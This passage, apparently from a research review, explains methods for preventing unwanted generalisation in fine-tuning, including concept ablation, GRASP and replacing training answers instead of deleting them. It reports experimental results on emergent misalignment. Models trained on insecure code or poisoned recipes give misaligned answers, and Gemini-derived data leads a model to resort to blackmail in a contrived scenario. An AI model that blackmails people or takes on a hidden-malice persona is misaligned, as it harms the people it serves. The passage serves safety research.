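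Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a common principle behind several of these methods. When training rewards answers but penalises departures from the original model, the ideal result is

ln(new probability of an answer) = ln(old probability) + (1/β) Σ ln cᵢ + constant

where cᵢ measures how strongly the answer shows concept i, and β is the strength of the penalty. If a prompt, an adapter or an added activation already raises the old probability of flattering answers by the right amount, training has no reason to add a term for flattery. The sum treats the concepts as independent, which is not the case for traits such as playfulness and empathy.

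Casademunt and colleagues used concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. They identify directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, then remove the part of the activations along those directions throughout fine-tuning. The model can't use the concept to lower its loss, so training is unlikely to strengthen it.

Adding a concept during training and removing it can both keep a model from learning to rely on it. This is a problem for a simple version of the representation view, in which a model learns whatever is easiest to use, because adding a concept should make it easier to use. Both methods weaken the gradient that would teach the model to rely on the concept. Adding the concept leaves little error for training to correct, and removing it prevents the error from changing how the model uses the concept. Riché, Tan and colleagues compared methods across nine setups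 and found that concept ablation did worse on average than inoculation prompting or adapters, but the uncertainty was wide.

### GRASP: finding the spurious factor in the weights

Concept ablation requires someone to know which concept to remove. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, which finds that concept without labels and then changes only the gradient.

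The person who assembles the data chooses a task T, such as writing insecure code, and their way of obtaining the examples also gives them a shared trait S, such as the persona of someone hiding their intentions. T and S always occur together in the data because the curator's choice causes both, although neither causes the other. In the educational control, the curator kept the task but changed the persona, and broad misalignment largely disappeared.

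GRASP works with LoRA, in which the update ΔW to a weight matrix is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients from all the examples. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split each gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and make three assumptions:

- **The spurious factor is coherent.** Its part of every gradient has the form α·**u****v**ᵀ, where **v** is the pattern that the weights read from their input and **u** is the pattern they write to their output. Only the positive strength α varies between examples.
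- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient M is spread about evenly over r different patterns, because insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability. The strongest of these patterns is then no larger than |M|/√r, where |M| is the overall size of M.
- **The spurious factor is surprising.** Its average strength ᾱ is much larger than |M|. The pre-trained model has no reason to expect malice in every coding answer, so the malice produces large gradients.

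A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into patterns of the form **u****v**ᵀ, ordered by strength. Under these assumptions, the spurious factor contributes one pattern of strength ᾱ to the average gradient, while the task contributes many weaker ones. The strongest pattern in ΔW, with directions **u**₁ and **v**₁, should therefore be close to the spurious one. The paper's first theorem states how close:

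|**u**₁·**u**| × |**v**₁·**v**| ≥ 1 − 2|M|/(ᾱ√r) − (a term that shrinks as 1/√N)

where N is the number of examples. A value of 1 means a perfect match. If ᾱ is four times |M| and the task has 25 patterns, the bound is 0.9 for large N. With a single task pattern it falls to 0.5. More data removes only the last term, so it can't compensate for a task that is too simple.

GRASP then takes three steps. It fine-tunes the model normally, finds the strongest pattern in each adapted weight matrix, and starts the fine-tuning again from the original model. This time, it subtracts the part of each gradient that lies along that pattern:

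g → g − ⟨g, **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ⟩ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ

If **u**₁ and **v**₁ both point along the first axis of a two-by-two matrix, the rule sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The original weights keep whatever they already contained along the pattern, so the model can still represent malice and use that knowledge, but training does not make the model rely on it more. According to a second theorem, in large datasets the rule removes nearly all of the spurious part and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task part.

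Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model and a small Qwen model. The last dataset consisted of financial posts from Reddit, about 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Insecure code on new coding tasks | 93.9% | 92.3% |
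| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Match with the style of the training data, 0–5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning finance posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| | Quality of financial content, 0–5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

In models trained on insecure code, the two versions of concept ablation left 0.5% and 2.4% of answers misaligned, and the models wrote insecure code in 84.8% and 87.3% of tasks. Projecting out a direction found with labelled answers left 0.6% of answers misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finding new ways to encode the persona. With GRASP, none of the 800 test answers were misaligned even after three passes, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

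The political result is weaker. The original model gave a right-leaning answer with probability 0.336, so GRASP removed just over half of the shift. This may be partly because the neutral posts violate the first assumption, that every example pushes towards the spurious factor. The original model also scored 1.69 for financial content, so GRASP only limited the damage from this training.

The insecure-code result is good evidence that broad misalignment can depend on a small, shared part of the weight update, separate from most of the changes that let the model do the task. That fits the persona view, in which one inferred character links many behaviours, but also any other account in which the harmful behaviours share a representation. The misalignment scores come from general questions, so they don't show whether code-like prompts would bring the behaviour back.

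GRASP would probably not help with the code-or-prose classifier. Detecting code is about as coherent a task as detecting Spanish, so the second assumption fails, and both features always predict the same label in that data. The strongest pattern in the update would probably be a mixture of the two, like the direction the probe learned, and removing it would also remove the intended feature. GRASP only identifies the dominant pattern in the update, so a person still has to judge whether that pattern is spurious.

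### Removing examples or replacing their author

A remedy that seems simpler is to delete the examples that show an unwanted trait. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits, including overconfidence and cheerfulness, in the training data of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that, for diffuse traits, filtering out the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable than prompting, steering the activations or correcting the reward.

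Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind studied the same problem in Gemini 3 Flash. They wanted to trace three traits the model showed after supervised fine-tuning: doubting that the year was 2026, using blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing negative emotion when users kept saying it was wrong. Filtering often worked surprisingly poorly, so they looked for the cause by changing who had written the answers.

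In one experiment, researchers trained the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. With answers from the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. With OLMo's original answers, which came from two other models, these traits largely disappeared. Training on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 confirmed that it mattered which model wrote the answers.

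Engels and Nanda then changed only the prompts most relevant to each trait. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where an answer involved role-play.

| Relevant prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Present |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Still present |

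Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers was enough to remove a trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers considered seven explanations for why filtering fails.

| Explanation | What the experiments indicate |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still open |
| Subliminal learning passes on the trait | Unlikely, since teacher and student had different starting weights |
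| The model learns that it is Gemini and adopts Gemini's traits from pre-training text | Unlikely in a simple form, since the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining answers imply an Assistant that has the trait | Still open |
| The prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on pre-training | Possible for negative emotion, not for the other two |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Not for date confusion or blackmail |
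| Pre-training fixes the trait whatever follows | Not for date confusion or blackmail |

An invented example shows how the fourth explanation could work. Suppose 70 of 1,000 answers mention a date. Each of those 70 is 1.5 times as likely to come from an Assistant that doubts the date as from one that doesn't, and each of the other 930 is 1.01 times as likely. If the odds start out even, the 930 answers alone raise them to about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the doubting Assistant, so deleting the 70 hardly matters. But if the 70 are replaced with answers that are each 1.5 times as likely to come from an Assistant that doesn't doubt the date, the odds fall to about 200 million to 1 against. Treating training as literal updating of odds exaggerates these numbers, but the example shows why deletion and replacement can have such different effects.

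The result can also be explained without personas. Deleting the date prompts leaves the model with no examples of how to treat dates, so it must generalise from the remaining examples. Replacing the answers shows it what to do in the situations where the trait would appear. Any account in which counterexamples matter would predict some difference between deleting the prompts and replacing the answers. When Engels and Nanda mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers. They consider this mild evidence for an explanation based on personas.

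Blackmail was less predictable. Training on Gemini's answers to 89 prompts, selected because one of the models had refused a request, was enough to increase it. A filter for role-play would have missed most of these prompts.

Harmless examples also have to cover the right situations, because they teach a model where to behave well. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them again on 10,000 harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost vanished, but they were still about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt asked for the answer to be formatted as Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned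 when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.
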